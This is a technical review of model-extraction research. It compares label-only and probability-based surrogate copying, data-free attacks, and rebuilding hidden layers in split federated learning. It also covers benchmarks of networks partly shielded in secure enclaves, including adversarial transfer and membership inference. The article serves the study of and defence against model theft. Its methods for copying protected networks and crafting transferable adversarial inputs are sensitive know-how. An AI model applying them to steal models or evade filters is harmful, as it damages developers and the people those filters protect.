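The researchers then sorted the test pictures into ten groups by difficulty and measured each surrogate's fidelity in each group. Fidelity fell as difficulty rose for all four attacks they tested. The surrogates also agreed with the protected network much less often when it was wrong than when it was right.

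All these surrogates trained on probabilities, and the experiment had no label-only version. The overall results still put limits on what a label-only version could have shown. Take the CIFAR-10 attack with CIFAR-100 photographs, where the protected network was wrong on 5.64% of test pictures. The label-only surrogate had 66.88% accuracy and 67.98% fidelity. Pictures that both networks got right count towards both figures, so the difference depends only on the pictures the protected network got wrong:

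shared mistakes − pictures only the surrogate got right = 67.98 − 66.88 = 1.10

These two shares can't add up to more than 5.64% of the pictures, so the shared mistakes lie between 1.10% and 3.37%. The label-only surrogate repeated between 20% and 60% of the protected network's mistakes and at least 68% of the network's correct answers. The same calculation for the surrogate trained on probabilities gives 27% to 63% of the mistakes and at least 82% of the correct answers. Both surrogates were less faithful where the protected network was wrong. The ranges for mistakes overlap too much to tell whether hiding the probabilities made them harder to copy.

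Difficulty may also help explain why these attacks work so poorly with labels alone. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured the difficulty of the query pictures and found very few easy ones. A CIFAR-10 network has no class for a lamp, for example, so given a picture of one, it might assign 40% to "ship", 35% to "aeroplane" and the rest to other classes. The probabilities show which features of the lamp the network associates with each class. The label "ship" leaves out this information, so the surrogate trains as if the network had assigned 100% to "ship".

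### Temperature scaling

Copiers can learn more from probabilities by rescaling them before training, because trained classifiers are often overconfident. Suppose a network produces logits of 12 for cat, 5 for fox and 1 for truck. The probabilities are 99.91%, 0.09% and 0.002%, and a surrogate that trains on them directly learns little beyond "cat". Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 first gives 54.7%, 27.1% and 18.2%, so the order of the other two classes now affects the training.

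The copier sees only the probabilities, but Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, proved that these are enough. The logarithm of a probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every class:

log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. The unknown term therefore cancels:

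softmax(log p / T) = softmax(z / T)

Zhu and colleagues call this the first demonstration that temperature scaling works when a copier sees only outputs. However, Jagielski and colleagues used an equivalent formula, with a power of 1/*T*, in 2019.

On CIFAR-10, higher temperatures made the surrogate learn faster and end up more accurate, with little change above *T* = 10. In a test with 50,000 queries using the kind of images the protected network was built for, Knockoff Nets reached 91.56% accuracy. A version that apparently differed mainly in its temperature scaling reached 94.11%, close to the protected network's 94.97%.

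Changing the temperature has no effect on a hard label, which gives 1 to the winning class and 0 to the others, because 1 and 0 stay the same when raised to any positive power. The copier can soften the label by moving some probability to the other classes, but has to spread it evenly or guess where it belongs. Rounding can also hide the differences between the losing classes. An app that rounded the scores in the example to the nearest per cent would return 100, 0 and 0.

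If the surrogates in experiments like those above trained on unscaled probabilities, their accuracy may understate how much probabilities can help a copier who uses temperature scaling.

### Label-only attacks without real data

In a data-free attack, the copier has no images from the protected network's task. DFME, one such attack, trains a generator to produce images on which the surrogate and the protected network disagree, because the surrogate can learn most from those. To improve the generator, the copier needs to know how changing an image would change the protected network's output. DFME estimates this by altering the image very slightly and comparing the probabilities before and after. The estimate fails when the copier sees only labels, because such a small alteration almost never changes the predicted class.

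Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, avoided the problem by using the surrogate as a stand-in for the protected network. The copier owns the surrogate and can calculate exactly how its output responds to a change in the image. Their method, DFMS-HL, trains the generator to make images that resemble a set of "proxy" pictures. These can be photographs of unrelated things or just computer-generated shapes in grey-scale. The generator also has to spread its images evenly over the classes, which it does by minimising:

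L_div = Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

Here αⱼ is the average probability that the surrogate gives class *j* over a batch of images. With ten classes, the loss is 0 if the surrogate assigns every image to the same class with certainty, and reaches its minimum of −2.30 if the average probabilities are equal. Balance matters particularly when only labels are available, because they give no direct information about a class that is never the top prediction. Adding this term raised the surrogate's accuracy by about six percentage points.

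With these shapes as the proxy pictures and about 8 million queries, DFMS-HL reached 85.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the protected network it copied scored 93.83%. Sanyal and colleagues report that ZSDB3KD, an earlier label-only method, reached 50.18% and needed 4 billion queries. But when Beetham and colleagues ran DFMS-HL against their own CIFAR-10 network, it reached 79.61%, while the original paper reports 84.51% for a protected network with the same architecture and almost the same accuracy.

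Beetham and colleagues instead train two surrogates, S₁ and S₂, and have the generator look for images on which they disagree. For any image *x* and protected network *T*, the triangle inequality gives:

‖S₁(x) − S₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖S₁(x) − T(x)‖ + ‖S₂(x) − T(x)‖

If the surrogates' outputs for an image differ, at least one of them must also differ from the protected network's. The copier can therefore search for informative images by comparing the surrogates, and query the protected network only to get its outputs for those images. For the same number of training steps, this takes five-sevenths as many queries as DFME.

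They also used the two-surrogate method to continue training a surrogate from DFMS. Label-only accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.61% to 85.06%, and accuracy with probabilities rose from 88.51% to 89.38%. The gap therefore fell from 8.9 points to 4.3, although the 8.9-point figure may be too large, because the paper's supplement gives 83.02% instead of 88.51%. The better choice of images still helped the label-only surrogate substantially. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023), which tries to copy a network's resistance to adversarial examples as well as its accuracy, also found that the choice of images mattered. It tested two simple label-only attacks on CIFAR-10. The one that queried adversarial examples reached 67.78% accuracy, and the one that queried examples chosen for their uncertainty reached 74.24%.

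All these methods compensate for missing scores by choosing better queries, but none recovers the information missing from each answer, and most need a great many queries. Shi and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10 with only 5,000 queries. DFMS-HL reached 11.17% and DisGuide, a label-only successor from 2023, reached 12.57%, compared with 10% for guessing. The generators produced little more than noise. Shi and colleagues also report that two further methods from 2024 still need millions of queries.

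The attack uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that others have already trained, so the copier only has to know the names of the classes. Without the initial training on generated images, label-only accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.8% to 47.9%. Calling the attack "data-free" is generous, because although the copier doesn't have to collect real images, Stable Diffusion learned from a huge collection of them.

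### When the missing scores matter

The gap was smallest on easy tasks. Beetham and colleagues found differences of 0.3 points or less for digits and house numbers, even with synthetic images. On digits, both surrogates were so accurate that they must have agreed with the protected network on roughly 99% of test pictures.

The gap between copying from probabilities and copying from labels alone didn't always grow with the number of classes. It was larger on Fashion-MNIST, with ten kinds of clothing, than on 43 kinds of traffic sign. But it was usually much wider on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten. It roughly tripled for Beetham and colleagues' two-surrogate method and at least doubled for both versions of Knockoff Nets, but was about nine points on both datasets for DFMS. CIFAR-100 is also a harder task, with a tenth as many training pictures per class, so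 these results don't show how much of the increase came from having more classes.

A small gap can also mean that both surrogates are poor copies. One of the weaker attacks in Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' study queried the protected network with altered versions of 1,000 real CIFAR-100 images. Its fidelity was 19.13% with probabilities and 8.29% with labels. That gap of 11 points is much smaller than 30, but the surrogate trained on labels agreed with the protected network less than half as often as the one trained on probabilities.

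Realistic query images seem to help label-only copying more than copying from probabilities. When Sanyal and colleagues used grey-scale shapes as the proxy pictures for CIFAR-10, surrogates trained on labels reached 84.51% accuracy and those trained on probabilities reached 91.24%. With photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, they reached 92.06% and 93.96%, a gap of 1.9 points. The table omits these comparisons because the surrogates trained on probabilities had 20 million queries and the label-only ones had 8 million. The extra queries may explain part of each gap, although label-only accuracy had levelled off by 8 million queries in a separate test.

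On CIFAR-100, where the protected network scored 78.52%, the same label-only method reached 43.56% with shapes and 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs. A label-only surrogate can therefore come close in accuracy even with a hundred classes, if the copier has suitable pictures and about 10 million queries. Knockoff Nets also used CIFAR-10 photographs to copy a CIFAR-100 network, but with 50,000 queries its label-only surrogate reached only 23.20%. The attacks differ in other ways too, so the query budget may not explain the whole difference.

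None of the three studies varied the query budget for both probabilities and labels, so they don't directly show whether the gap narrows as queries increase. Lanzillotta and colleagues' distillation experiments suggest that it does, since replacing soft outputs with hard labels reduced their students' accuracy most when data was scarce.

The studies also don't cover a copier who has many pictures of exactly the kind the protected network was trained on. The accuracy gap would probably be small in that case, because the protected networks also learned from hard labels, and a network that is right on 95% of such pictures returns labels almost as good as the true ones. With 50,000 of these labels, a CIFAR-10 copier could train in nearly the same way as the original developer and should get a similarly accurate network. The copy's fidelity would be less certain, because even two networks trained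 on the same labels make some different mistakes.

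## Rebuilding the hidden last layers of a split network

The surrogates in the previous experiments had to learn a whole network from its answers. When an enclave holds only the last layers, the device's owner can read the early layers, including their weights, and has to rebuild only the rest. Split federated learning divides a network in the same way, except that the hidden layers run on a server. Experiments on split federated learning measure how much access to the early layers helps someone copy the hidden ones.

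### How split federated learning works

Federated learning lets several parties, called clients, train one network without pooling their data. In the standard version the server regularly sends every client the whole network, so any client can keep a copy. In the split version, clients hold only the early layers. For each training picture:

1. The client runs the early layers and sends the resulting activations to the server, along with the picture's true label.
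2. The server runs the remaining layers and computes the loss.
3. The server returns the gradient, which tells the client how a change in each activation would change the loss.
4. The client uses the gradient to update the early layers.

After each pass through the data, the server averages the clients' early layers. It never has to return predictions, so a client can't simply collect them as training data.

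*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) examines whether a dishonest client can rebuild the server's layers. The experiments hid the last two, five or eight layers of VGG-11, an 11-layer image network with 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The client had 1,000 training images when the server was fine-tuning an existing network, and 5,000 when it was training one from scratch.

The protected network computes h(g(x)), where g stands for the exposed early layers and h for the hidden last layers. The surrogate computes ĥ(g(x)), where ĥ is the copier's replacement for h.

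Both networks use the same *g*, so they lose the same information. If the early layers produce almost identical activations for a blurred cat and a blurred dog, neither *h* nor ĥ can easily separate them. The surrogate therefore tends to share some of the original's mistakes, an advantage that a copier who trains every layer doesn't have.

### True labels and soft labels from gradients

The study tests five attacks. The two most relevant to enclaves are Train-ME and SoftTrain-ME (ME stands for "model extraction").

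In Train-ME, the client keeps the early layers fixed and trains new last layers on its own pictures, using their true labels. The client needs only the early layers from the server.

SoftTrain-ME replaces the true labels with soft labels derived from the server's gradients. Gradients can supply these because they depend on the protected network's probabilities. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the target:

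∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

Take the earlier picture that the network scored as 70.5% cat, 25.9% fox and 3.5% truck. If its true label is cat, the three derivatives are −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035, and they show that fox was the runner-up. The client doesn't see these numbers directly, because the hidden layers mix them on the way back:

∇ₐL = Jᵀ(p − y)

Here *a* is the activations at the split, and *J* contains the rate at which each logit changes with each activation. The gradient still carries some information about the classes that were not predicted, whereas a label-only enclave would return only the label "cat".

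### Fifty labelled pictures

A year later, the same research group returned to the problem in *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They again used VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, with the last five layers hidden and the network training from scratch. The copier knew the layout of the hidden layers but not their weights. The protected network's accuracy was about 90%.

The table gives the surrogate's accuracy in per cent. "Early start" means the copier trained the new layers alongside the protected network from the beginning, instead of after that network had finished training. EMGAN adds artificial pictures from generators that the copier trains with the server's gradients.

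| Labelled pictures | Train-ME | Train-ME with early start | EMGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.71 | 76.34 | 83.65 |
| 100 | 80.78 | 82.00 | 84.35 |
| 200 | 83.35 | 84.56 | 85.85 |

Fifty pictures is about five per class. In Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a surrogate trained on 250 queried pictures reached only 53.6% fidelity. The comparison is rough because the networks and measures differ, but the known early layers probably explain much of the difference.

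Gradients helped most when the copier had very few labels. EMGAN's advantage over Train-ME with an early start was 7.3 points with 50 pictures and 1.3 points with 200. The owner of a device with an enclave gets no gradients, but on these figures that is a small disadvantage for anyone who can label a few hundred pictures.

With no real pictures, EMGAN reached 81.25%, compared with 45.45% for the best earlier attack of this kind. This result depends entirely on gradients, so it doesn't apply to an enclave that returns only labels.

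### Why a deeper hidden block is harder to copy

In *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, the surrogate's fidelity fell as the hidden block grew. Li and colleagues found that accuracy and fidelity both fell as they increased the number of hidden layers from five to six, seven and eight. They suggest that leaving clients with fewer layers could be an effective defence, and list a large hidden block as a limitation of their attack.

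One reason is the number of weights the copier has to learn. The standard VGG-11 has eight convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, followed by three fully connected layers. The table shows what each split would hide in that design.

| Layers hidden | Layers exposed | Contents of the hidden block | Convolutional weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | The last two fully connected layers | None |
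| 5 | 6 | All three fully connected layers and the last two convolutional ones | 4.7 million (51%) |
| 8 | 3 | All three fully connected layers and the last five convolutional ones | 8.8 million (96%) |

When eight layers are hidden, the copier has to learn nearly all the network's convolutional filters from the same few thousand pictures. The exposed layers contribute little, and the task is close to training a network from scratch.

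In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) offer a further explanation, beyond weight counts, for why the last layers are so easy to replace. They attached a linear probe, a single layer that computes weighted sums, to each layer of a trained network and measured how well it classified pictures from that layer's activations. In a 19-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh layer reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The remaining twelve layers, which they call the tunnel, mainly compressed the activations, moving pictures of the same class closer together and the classes further apart.

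If the exposed part of the network extends into the tunnel, the copier therefore starts with activations that already fall into fairly distinct groups. A few labelled pictures per class may be enough to match each group to its class. If the exposed part ends earlier, the copier also has to learn the features that create the groups.

A 16-layer VGG network also needed seven layers to reach 95% of its final accuracy, so the number of useful layers in these networks didn't grow with total depth. If VGG-11 is similar, hiding its last two layers leaves all seven useful layers exposed, hiding five conceals roughly the last one, and hiding eight conceals more than half. Masarczyk and colleagues didn't test VGG-11, so these boundaries are only a guess, but they fit the fall in fidelity.

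The number of layers worth hiding also depends on the architecture and the task. In a 34-layer ResNet, probes reached 95% of the final accuracy at layer 20 on CIFAR-10 but only at layer 29 on CIFAR-100. By that threshold, hiding the last eight layers would leave the useful features exposed in the CIFAR-10 network but conceal some of them in the CIFAR-100 network.

However, linear probes measure accuracy, and a surrogate with a simple replacement for the tunnel could be accurate without being faithful to the original. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network's performance fell sharply, so these layers do affect its answers. The tunnel also discards features that would help with unfamiliar pictures. In most tests, the last layer before the tunnel was the best one for classifying pictures from another dataset. A surrogate without a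 tunnel might therefore disagree with the original on unfamiliar pictures because it classifies them more accurately.

### How an enclave differs

Train-ME uses the true labels of the copier's own pictures, whereas an enclave returns the protected network's predicted labels. A network with 91.89% accuracy would mislabel about 81 of 1,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures. On those pictures, true labels would train the surrogate to disagree with the network instead of repeating its mistakes, as the enclave's labels would.

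In *Copycat CNN*, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018) compared the two kinds of label by keeping the pictures the same and changing only the labels. They copied whole networks, without access to any of the protected network's layers. The surrogates started from publicly available weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the classes.

| Task | Protected network | Copier's pictures, true labels | Copier's pictures, network's labels | 3.4 million public pictures, network's labels |
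|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial expressions (7 classes) | 88.7 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
| Objects (9 classes) | 95.3 | 82.1 | 90.0 | 94.0 |
| Crosswalks in satellite images (2 classes) | 95.8 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 |

The copier did better with the protected network's labels on all three tasks, by 0.9 to 7.9 points. This suggests that Train-ME underestimates what a copier could do with an enclave's answers, but the size of the difference may not carry over. For objects and crosswalks, the test pictures came from the same source as the protected network's training data, while the copier's came from elsewhere, so the network's labels may have helped the surrogate adapt to the test source. For facial expressions, the test pictures came from a third source, and the gain was under a point. In the split-learning experiments, the copier had less to gain because its pictures came from the protected network's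 own training set, where the network's labels would mostly match the true ones.

The number of available labels is probably a more important difference. A client in split learning can train only on pictures whose labels it already knows, while an enclave labels any picture its owner feeds in. On the object task, Correia-Silva and colleagues used 3.4 million public pictures, and their copy came within 1.3 points of the protected network's accuracy. They describe these pictures as unrelated to the task, which overstates the difference, because the collections contain many ordinary objects and animals.

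A copier can also use the enclave to fill gaps in their data. Li and colleagues gave each client pictures from only two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With 50 real pictures, EMGAN's accuracy fell to 19.49%, roughly what a surrogate would get if it recognised two classes and missed the rest. A device owner with the same narrow collection could find pictures of other things and have the enclave label them.

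The lack of gradients makes the hidden layers harder for the device's owner to copy. SoftTrain-ME has no equivalent when the enclave only runs a finished network and returns a label, so its results can't show how well label-only distillation would work. They are closer to what would happen if the enclave also returned probabilities.

A finished network doesn't change while someone is copying it. Li and colleagues report that the earlier gradient-based attacks lost more than 40 points of accuracy when the protected network was still training from scratch, because the same picture produced very different gradients at different times. The fine-tuning experiments, where the network was nearly fixed, are therefore a better guide to attacks on a network in an enclave.

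Designers also choose the split for different reasons in split learning and in enclaves. In split learning, the server might reconstruct a client's pictures from the activations it receives, and this is harder when the client holds more layers. Li and colleagues therefore assume that clients hold six layers of VGG-11 for CIFAR-10, which leaves five to hide. An enclave on the user's own device doesn't raise this concern, but its limited memory and speed also favour a small hidden block.

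### Work since 2024

Much later research on split networks concerns attacks by the server. *Model Rake* (2025) proposes a defence against servers that copy the clients' early layers, and *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) uses "functionality stealing" for an attack in which the server imitates those layers to reconstruct private data. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) studies an attack that reconstructs a user's pictures when the user's device runs the early layers of a finished network and a cloud server runs the rest. This arrangement is closer to an enclave than split learning is, since the cloud may return the final output to the device, but the attack doesn't test whether the user could rebuild the cloud's layers.

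Research on language models provides a more direct test. Some developers want to install a model on a customer's computers while keeping a few layers secret. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2025) finds that a copier who queries such a model can replace a hidden final layer and obtain a "functionally equivalent" model. The term must be looser than in Jagielski and colleagues' definition, because queries alone can't establish that two large language models agree on every possible input.

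The paper also finds that hiding early layers protects the model better than hiding the same number of late ones. An earlier version, *Archilles’ Heel in Semi-open LLMs* (2024), explains this theoretically. If the copier slightly misestimates an early layer, every later layer receives the wrong input, and the copy will probably fail. Errors in late layers do limited damage because they pass through fewer layers. This agrees with the image experiments, where hiding a short final block gave weak protection, and suggests that the position of the hidden layers matters as well as their number.

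*Taylor Unswift* (2024) reports a failed attempt to rebuild the hidden weights of the MLP layers in Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. MLP layers occur throughout the model, so this wasn't a final block. The researchers replaced the hidden weights with random ones and trained them to match the original model's output distribution. They measured the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The original scored 12.72 and the rebuilt model 256.62 (the paper's text gives 265.62).

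This copier had access to more than labels and still failed, which fits the idea that early and widely spread weights are hard to recover. But the researchers were testing their own defence, and a copier with more data or better training might do better.

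## The 2024 benchmark of partly shielded networks that return only labels

In the split-learning experiments, copiers learned from true labels or gradients, which an enclave does not provide. Zhang and colleagues tested enclaves directly. They took five published ways of splitting a network, assumed each returned only labels, and measured how closely a copier with a small query budget could reproduce the network. Their preprint appeared in 2023, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy published the work in 2024. The fidelity and transfer figures below come from the preprint because the conference version moves them to a website.

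### Five schemes, five networks and four datasets

The researchers chose one scheme for each of the five types of split and configured each as its designers had. They left out eNNclave because it lowered accuracy too much in their tests.

| Scheme | What the enclave holds | What the copier can read |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer, which computes the class scores | All the earlier layers |
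| Serdab | The first four layers | All the later layers |
| Magnitude | The 1% of weights with the largest values, and the ReLU operations | The other 99% of the weights |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers | The other layers, with their weights multiplied by a number to conceal them |
| ShadowNet | The ReLU operations | All the convolutional filters, in disguised form |

The benchmark tested each scheme on five image networks: AlexNet (an early design), ResNets with 18 and 34 layers, and VGG networks with 16 and 19 layers. Each network learned four tasks. Three used the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, which has ten classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. The fourth was to sort photographs of faces from UTKFace into four racial groups. This gives 20 tests of each scheme.

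The cap of 1% of the training examples meant fewer than 500 queries for each CIFAR dataset, which has 50,000 training pictures, or fewer than 50 labels per class on CIFAR-10 and fewer than five on CIFAR-100. For UTKFace, which has 19,800 training pictures, it meant fewer than 198 queries. The paper gives only this upper limit, not the exact number of queries, for the main experiments.

For comparison, the researchers also attacked each network with no shielding and with whole-model shielding.

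### How the copier uses the exposed weights

In this benchmark, the developer fine-tunes a public pre-trained model on private data, which changes weights throughout the network. The researchers assume that the copier can work out the network's architecture and find a matching public model.

The copier overwrites the public model's weights with those the split exposes, then trains this partial copy of the protected network on the labels the enclave returns. When the whole model is shielded, no weights are exposed, so the copier trains the unmodified public model on the labels.

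With DarkneTZ, the copier can read all the weights except those in the last layer. In a ResNet-18, that layer takes 512 feature values and computes one weighted sum for each class. For ten classes, it has 5,130 parameters (512 × 10 weights and 10 biases), out of about 11 million in the whole network. For 100 classes, it has 51,300. A public model's last layer normally sorts pictures into different classes from the protected network's, so the copier probably has to learn this layer from the labels alone.

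Under whole-model shielding, the same few hundred labels have to teach the surrogate everything that the private data changed, across all 11 million weights.

### Hiding only the last layer

Each cell in the table gives fidelity in per cent, first for DarkneTZ with only the last layer in the enclave, and then for whole-model shielding.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
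| AlexNet | 83.62 / 24.81 | 52.47 / 11.72 | 89.84 / 15.99 | 95.64 / 49.36 |
| ResNet-18 | 88.97 / 20.16 | 75.72 / 15.49 | 93.10 / 21.46 | 92.51 / 46.55 |
| ResNet-34 | 89.17 / 11.78 | 81.16 / 17.70 | 93.83 / 20.99 | 95.23 / 45.23 |
| VGG-16 | 91.62 / 14.93 | 73.45 / 11.38 | 96.40 / 19.31 | 94.96 / 46.50 |
| VGG-19 | 93.99 / 10.75 | 76.06 / 10.66 | 97.39 / 19.55 | 96.19 / 43.98 |

Copies of DarkneTZ networks agreed with the originals 87.6% of the time on average, compared with 23.9% for copies made under whole-model shielding. The least faithful DarkneTZ copy, at 52.47%, still agreed with its original more often than the best copy under whole-model shielding, at 49.36%.

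For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the surrogate predicted the same label as the protected network on 8,897 of the 10,000 test images when the last layer was hidden, and on 2,016 when the whole network was hidden. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 7,572 and 1,549.

The 88.97% is also higher than the 80% to 81% that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 surrogates reached with 50,000 full sets of probabilities. The comparison is rough because those surrogates were trained on photographs of other things, but it still suggests that reading the earlier layers can help a copier more than seeing the probabilities.

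Much of this agreement comes from both networks being right. The protected ResNet-18 was 95.47% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the surrogate 87.55%, so they had to agree on at least 83% of the pictures. Fidelity exceeds the surrogate's accuracy by 1.42 points, and the protected network is wrong on 4.53% of pictures. By the same reasoning as for the whole-network copies, the surrogate therefore repeated between 31% and 66% of the protected network's mistakes. On CIFAR-100 the range is 28% to 64%. These surrogates are good substitutes for the protected networks, but they are less reliable for predicting the protected networks' mistakes.

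The benchmark lacks a control to show how much the enclave's answers contributed to the copy. A copier could give the same partial copy a new last layer and train it on a few hundred pictures with their true labels, as in Train-ME. If that surrogate agreed with the protected network about as often as the one trained on the enclave's labels, those labels would have added little to what the exposed layers already revealed.

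A copier can use an unshielded network as it is, so fidelity should be 100%, but the reported values run from 93.43% to 99.95%. Perhaps the researchers trained these copies further on the queried labels too, which made them slightly less faithful. If so, a copier who kept the exposed layers fixed might copy a DarkneTZ network more faithfully than the benchmark reports.

That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the figures are incompatible. The unshielded copy of ResNet-18 on UTKFace agreed with the protected network on 96.96% of pictures, so their accuracies could differ by at most 3.04 points, but the reported accuracies, 90.78% and 86.97%, differ by 3.81. The researchers may have taken them from separately trained networks. Differences of a few points between schemes therefore mean little, though errors of this size can't explain a gap of more than 60 points.

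### Fooling the original through the copy

The DarkneTZ surrogates were even better for preparing adversarial attacks. The researchers altered pictures with seven steps of PGD and tested how often they also fooled the protected network. This transfer rate ranged from 95.15% to 100%, and was 100% in 16 of the 20 tests. When the whole model was shielded, it ranged from 4.15% to 27.46%.

The attack success rate was high even when the copy was poor. The surrogate for AlexNet on CIFAR-100 agreed with the original on about half the test pictures, yet 95.15% of the pictures crafted using it fooled the original.

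The shared layers probably explain this. PGD calculates how to alter a picture by working back through all the surrogate's layers. In a DarkneTZ surrogate, every layer but the last begins as an exact copy of the original's. A change that badly distorts the values reaching the surrogate's last layer will therefore distort them in the original too, and the original's last layer is unlikely to correct this. The spammer trying to get past one particular filter would gain almost as much from a DarkneTZ network as from an unprotected one.

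Whole-model shielding looks much stronger in this benchmark, but only against a copier that makes very few queries. Shi and colleagues' label-only surrogate reached a PGD success rate of 66.8% on CIFAR-10 with 150,000 queries, under almost the same limit on image changes as in the benchmark.

### The other four schemes

The table shows the average of the fidelity figures that Zhang and colleagues report for each scheme. CIFAR-100 has its own column because DarkneTZ did much better on that dataset.

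| Scheme | All 20 tests | CIFAR-100 | Other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shielding | 98.0 | 94.9 | 99.0 |
| ShadowNet | 92.5 | 94.0 | 92.0 |
| DarkneTZ | 87.6 | 71.8 | 92.8 |
| Serdab | 84.6 | 81.3 | 85.7 |
| SOTER | 82.4 | 78.5 | 83.7 |
| Magnitude | 76.8 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
| Whole-model shielding | 23.9 | 13.4 | 27.4 |

Hiding the last layer protected the network better than the other four schemes on CIFAR-100, but worse than all of them on the other three datasets. A likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has more classes. A last layer for 100 classes has about ten times as many weights as one for ten classes, and the copier had fewer than five labels per class to learn them from. More labels would remove much of that difficulty, so the advantage may not last.

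Serdab hides the early layers instead of the late ones and did about as well as DarkneTZ overall. In the language-model research, by contrast, hiding early layers gave better protection than hiding late ones. The difference may arise because the developer started from a public model. Further training on private data may change the general features in the early layers only slightly, so the copier can use the public versions in place of the hidden layers. If the developer had trained the whole network privately, the copier would have no such substitute, and hiding the early layers might work much better.

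Copies of networks protected by ShadowNet were the most faithful, with 100% fidelity for AlexNet on both CIFAR datasets. ShadowNet disguises the convolutional filters by adding random masks and shuffling their order. But it uses fewer masks than filters, so some filters share a mask, and subtracting one of these from another removes it. Each filter also still resembles its counterpart in the public model, which let the researchers restore more than 95% of the filters to their correct positions. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examines the security of disguised weights in partly shielded language models.

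A few very poor copies explain some of the lower averages. With Magnitude on CIFAR-10, the surrogate of ResNet-18 had 91.14% fidelity, while the surrogate of ResNet-34 had only 14.18%. With Serdab, the figures were 96.14% and 31.50%. The two networks have similar designs, and with Magnitude the copier could read 99% of the weights in both, so the surrogate's training probably failed in the ResNet-34 tests. A real copier who got such a result would try other training settings, so a developer shouldn't count these cases as successful protection.

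Transfer was also high for most of these schemes. Under SOTER and ShadowNet, it exceeded 90% in every test except AlexNet on STL10. The preprint's transfer figures for Serdab match its fidelity figures in all 20 rows. This must be an error, so Serdab's resistance to these attacks remains unknown.

### How much of the network has to be hidden

The obvious remedy is to put more layers in the enclave. The researchers started with the last layer and worked back toward the input, shielding more layers at each step and repeating the attack, until the surrogate was about as inaccurate as when the whole model was shielded. They measured the load on the enclave as the share of the network's computation (its additions and multiplications) that ran there.

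The benchmark also tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example was in a network's training data. If the network was trained on hospital scans, this could reveal that a certain person was a patient there. Networks tend to give higher confidence scores to examples they trained on, so the attacker looks for unusually high scores. The enclave withholds the protected network's scores, but the attacker can build a surrogate and use its scores instead. Half the pictures in these tests came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

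The table shows the average percentage of computation that had to run in the enclave. It covers AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on all four datasets.

| What the enclave holds | To match whole-model shielding against copying | To match it against membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82.13 | 16.51 |
| First layers | 94.88 | 68.46 |
| Largest weights | 90.60 | 56.05 |
| Random middle layers | 95.42 | 42.28 |

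Hiding the last layers was the most efficient option against both copying and membership inference, but it was far more practical against membership inference. To stop copying, the enclave had to hold the entire network in eight of the twelve tests. Three of the four exceptions were the UTKFace tests.

Across all five networks, a partial shield had to cover an average of about 81.5% of the computation to match whole-model shielding against copying as measured by fidelity, and about 93.4% as measured by adversarial transfer. A developer worried about evasion therefore has even less to gain from a partial shield.

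To see what these shares mean for speed, suppose that an enclave computes 30 times as slowly as a GPU, a figure the researchers take from earlier work. If a fraction *f* of the computation runs in the enclave, the time for one answer, compared with running everything on the GPU, is:

time = (1 − *f*) + 30*f*

At *f* = 0.165, this gives 5.8 times the GPU's time. At *f* = 0.82, it gives 24.8 times, compared with 30 times for shielding the whole model. Moving data between the GPU and the secure hardware would add more time. On average, then, a developer who splits the network to prevent copying saves only about a sixth of the time that shielding the whole model would take.

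The membership results also qualify Mo and colleagues' finding that hiding the output layer made the attack no better than guessing. In Zhang and colleagues' twelve tests, an attacker facing a hidden last layer was right 63.9% of the time on average, with results ranging from 52.8% to 81.1%. Unlike Mo and colleagues' attacker, this one first used the exposed layers and the labels to build a replacement for the hidden layer. In most tests, protecting the training data from such an attacker required hiding several layers, though these still accounted for only a small part of the network's computation.

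The researchers found no rule for choosing in advance how much of a network to hide. For AlexNet, hiding 39.44% of the computation was enough to prevent copying on STL10 and UTKFace, but CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 required hiding the whole network. A developer would have to run the attacks on each new combination of network and task.

They trace the problem to developers training the network on private data before splitting it, which spreads private information through all the layers, including those the developers later expose. Their design, TEESlice, splits the network first and trains only the part that will run in the enclave. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extend this design to large language models in *TEESlice*.

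### Why whole-model shielding looks so strong

All these comparisons depend on the whole-model baseline, whose surrogates had hardly learned their tasks. The VGG-19 surrogate reached 10.75% agreement on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes gives about 10%. Surrogates scored higher on UTKFace, at 44% to 49%, but that task has only four groups, so always naming the most common one would be right at least a quarter of the time, and more often if the groups differ in size.

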